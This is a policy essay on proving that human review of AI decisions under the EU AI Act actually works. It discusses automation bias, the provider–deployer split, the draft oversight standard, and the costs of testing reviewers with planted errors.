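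A standard psychological test for automation bias would make proof easier, but it might be weak evidence in court. Laux and Ruschemeier compare it with the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to detect unconscious prejudice. Psychologists still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour. A test that plants errors in the reviewer's own work avoids most of this problem because it measures the behaviour that matters legally.

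### Dividing responsibility between provider and deployer

The AI Act places the awareness duty on providers, in line with the EU's tradition of regulating products through their makers. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26, on deployers' duties, should be read as also requiring deployers to enable awareness as far as they control the causes. They call this interpretation plausible, so a deployer could still contest it in court.

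The split also gives providers a reason to make reviewers too distrustful of the software. A provider could show that it takes automation bias seriously by filling the screen with warnings that the software's output may be wrong. Caseworkers would then override more correct advice, which would harm the deployer and the claimants. The AI Act contains no explicit duty to prevent this.

Often a third company is involved, besides the system's provider and the employer that uses it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of an Italian bank on an abstract recruitment system built around another company's language model. The provider of such a system must meet the Act's requirements, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. The employer's recruiters then have trouble overseeing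 a system whose limits nobody has properly explained to them.

A test with planted errors is useful here because it requires only outputs, files and right answers, not access to the model's internals. But if the supplier updates the model without saying so, the result may no longer hold, so the contracts between the three companies should require notice of every update.

A drafter could connect the provider's duties with the deployer's like this:

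> The provider must test the system with people who do the work it is sold for, and must publish the caseload, training and evidence those people had. A deployer whose reviewers have a heavier caseload, less training or less evidence must repeat the test before using the system.

Under this clause, if a provider's reviewers passed the test with 30 files a day and an agency assigns its reviewers 300, the provider could not be blamed for the agency's workload, and the agency could not use the provider's result to defend itself. A provider might set unrealistically easy conditions to get a good score, but its customers would then have to match those conditions or pay for their own test.

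The AI Act also lets some providers avoid the oversight duties. Systems in listed areas such as education and credit scoring don't count as high-risk if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk of harm and meet one of several conditions. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may rely too much on a system only meant to support her, and that no authority checks the provider's judgment before the system goes on sale. They would require providers to consider this over-reliance, known as automation bias, before claiming the exemption.

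### The European standard on human oversight

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the detail missing from the AI Act. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standard on oversight refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence, and the requirements could change without an amendment to the Act. The reference would also cover algorithm aversion and other biases that the Act doesn't name.

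This would be better than writing a currently popular screen design into law. But a provider that looks up the state of research will find experiments in which the same kind of explanation helped on one task and did harm on another, and it can cite whichever suits its product. An independent body could reduce that problem by publishing a dated summary of the research every year. Laux and Ruschemeier think the "gold standard" could be a test of every oversight scheme. They doubt that EU legislators or standards bodies would require anything so costly, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

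The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The first harmonised standard to support the AI Act covers quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), updated on 2 December. DIN, the German standards body, published the oversight draft in English in August 2026 as Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and DIN's public consultation closed on 7 October. The draft has clauses on overload, measures for deployers to carry out and the independence of people who check biometric matches, as well as one headed "Testing for automation bias".

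How useful the two clauses on automation bias are to a regulator depends on what counts as a test. The regulator will learn a lot if providers have to plant errors and give reviewers a normal caseload, but almost nothing if they can hand out a quiz on the meaning of automation bias.

Critics of the draft may have little influence on the first edition. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary fast track for AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the two bodies skip the formal vote after a positive consultation, they will deal with comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a weak testing clause could remain in force for some time.

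Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because the harmonised standards were late, but chose fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are published. Until they are published, providers can use national guidance such as the human oversight guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), which offers practical recommendations.

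### Experiments, records and presumptions

A regulator can ask an organisation to prove that its reviewers affect its decisions, whether by running an experiment, keeping records, or rebutting a legal presumption that they don't.

| Proof | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | How much wrong advice reviewers catch, and whether they improve decisions | Whether anyone read a particular claimant's file | Staff time and expertise before use |
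| Records | Whether reviewers had the time, documents and authority to disagree | Whether they paid attention and decided well | Steady paperwork |
| Presumption | Who loses when the evidence is missing | Whether review works | Falls on careful organisations that can't prove their care |

Regulators who require testing often receive records that don't show whether human involvement works. In the United States, the certification scheme for health record software requires developers to test certain functions with users, including drug-interaction alerts and decision support. *Safety enhanced design* (2025) sets out how the scheme checks that developers designed these functions around their users: the developer submits documents, and a laboratory verifies what they describe. The scheme is a precedent for making companies test their products on users, but a laboratory that reads documents doesn't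 find out for itself whether doctors notice a wrong alert.

In Australia, Statement 27 of the government's technical standard requires agencies to verify human oversight and control through "controllability testing". Testing the controls can show that an override button works, but finding out whether people press it at the right time requires testing the people too.

Good records are still worth having. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template that developers, deployers, auditors and regulators can use to describe an oversight process and judge whether it is coherent, effective and feasible. The template is based on published requirements for effective oversight and was refined through case studies. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) goes through the Act's duties one by one and names a method for checking each, such as assessing whether operators can supervise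 the system and intervene when necessary. An agency that filled in such a form honestly would notice that 300 files are too many to review in a day. But an agency could describe an excellent process that nobody follows, so an inspector should compare the form with the log.

Presumptions require the least work from the regulator. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system operates autonomously and design its oversight accordingly. This is advice to deployers, not a rule of evidence, whereas Colorado's presumption of influence determines who must produce proof. Neither presumption can show that human review works, and an organisation may rebut a presumption with paperwork if the law accepts it.

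An agency should be allowed to start using the software with human review as a safeguard only if an experiment shows that the review works. It should then use records to check whether the office still works under the conditions of the test. If the agency has neither experiment nor records, the law should presume that the reviewer made no difference and give the claimant the same rights she would have against a fully automated decision.

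### The case against mandatory testing

The test described above takes a lot of staff time. If twenty caseworkers each decide 100 files at ten minutes a file, they spend 333 hours, or about 48 working days. Investigators also have to establish the right answers, and someone trained in experiments has to plan the test and interpret the results. Langer and colleagues warn that such testing may demand too many resources, and that an organisation may need several studies before it can draw reliable conclusions. A large benefits agency can manage this, since the 48 days come to about half a week for each caseworker. For a charity that uses software to allocate 40 places in a hostel, the cost of testing could well exceed the benefit of the software.

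Small deployers may also have too few reviewers to estimate how well reviewers in general perform. With a within-reviewer correlation of 0.1, estimating this to within 10 percentage points takes at least ten reviewers, however many files they read. An office with three caseworkers can still measure how well those three perform, using about 33 planted errors each. If one file in five is wrong, each person has to read 165 files, which takes nearly four working days, and the result is out of date when one of them leaves.

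Results may not carry over elsewhere either. A test in one benefits office is weak evidence about an office with different software, different documents or twice the caseload. Langer and colleagues add that nobody knows how often to repeat a test, for instance whether every software update or change of staff requires a new one. If every update requires a new test, agencies may put off updates that would fix known errors.

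These are good arguments against requiring everyone to do the full test, but weaker arguments for a checklist, because a checklist that doesn't predict whether people catch errors wastes money however little it costs. Vague duties also burden small businesses. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, a small company can't tell whether it complies, while a company with good lawyers can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

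Small deployers could rely on a shared test, run by the provider or by several offices together, as long as they keep to its conditions. They could also add a small check of their own. If reviewers catch half of all wrong advice, there is only about a 1% chance that they will catch fewer than two of ten planted errors. An office whose reviewers catch only one therefore has good reason to think that something is badly wrong, but catching six would prove very little.

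Walter, writing in The Parliament Magazine, calls for randomised trials in the assessment of high-risk systems. Such trials make most sense where one system affects many people and mistakes are hard to undo, as with a national fraud score. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so even a rule limited to that category would cover many small products. A legislature could instead require trials only above a threshold based on the number of people affected and the harm a wrong decision does to each. Below that threshold, deployers could either rely on a shared test or give everyone an easy appeal that keeps their payments going until someone has decided it.
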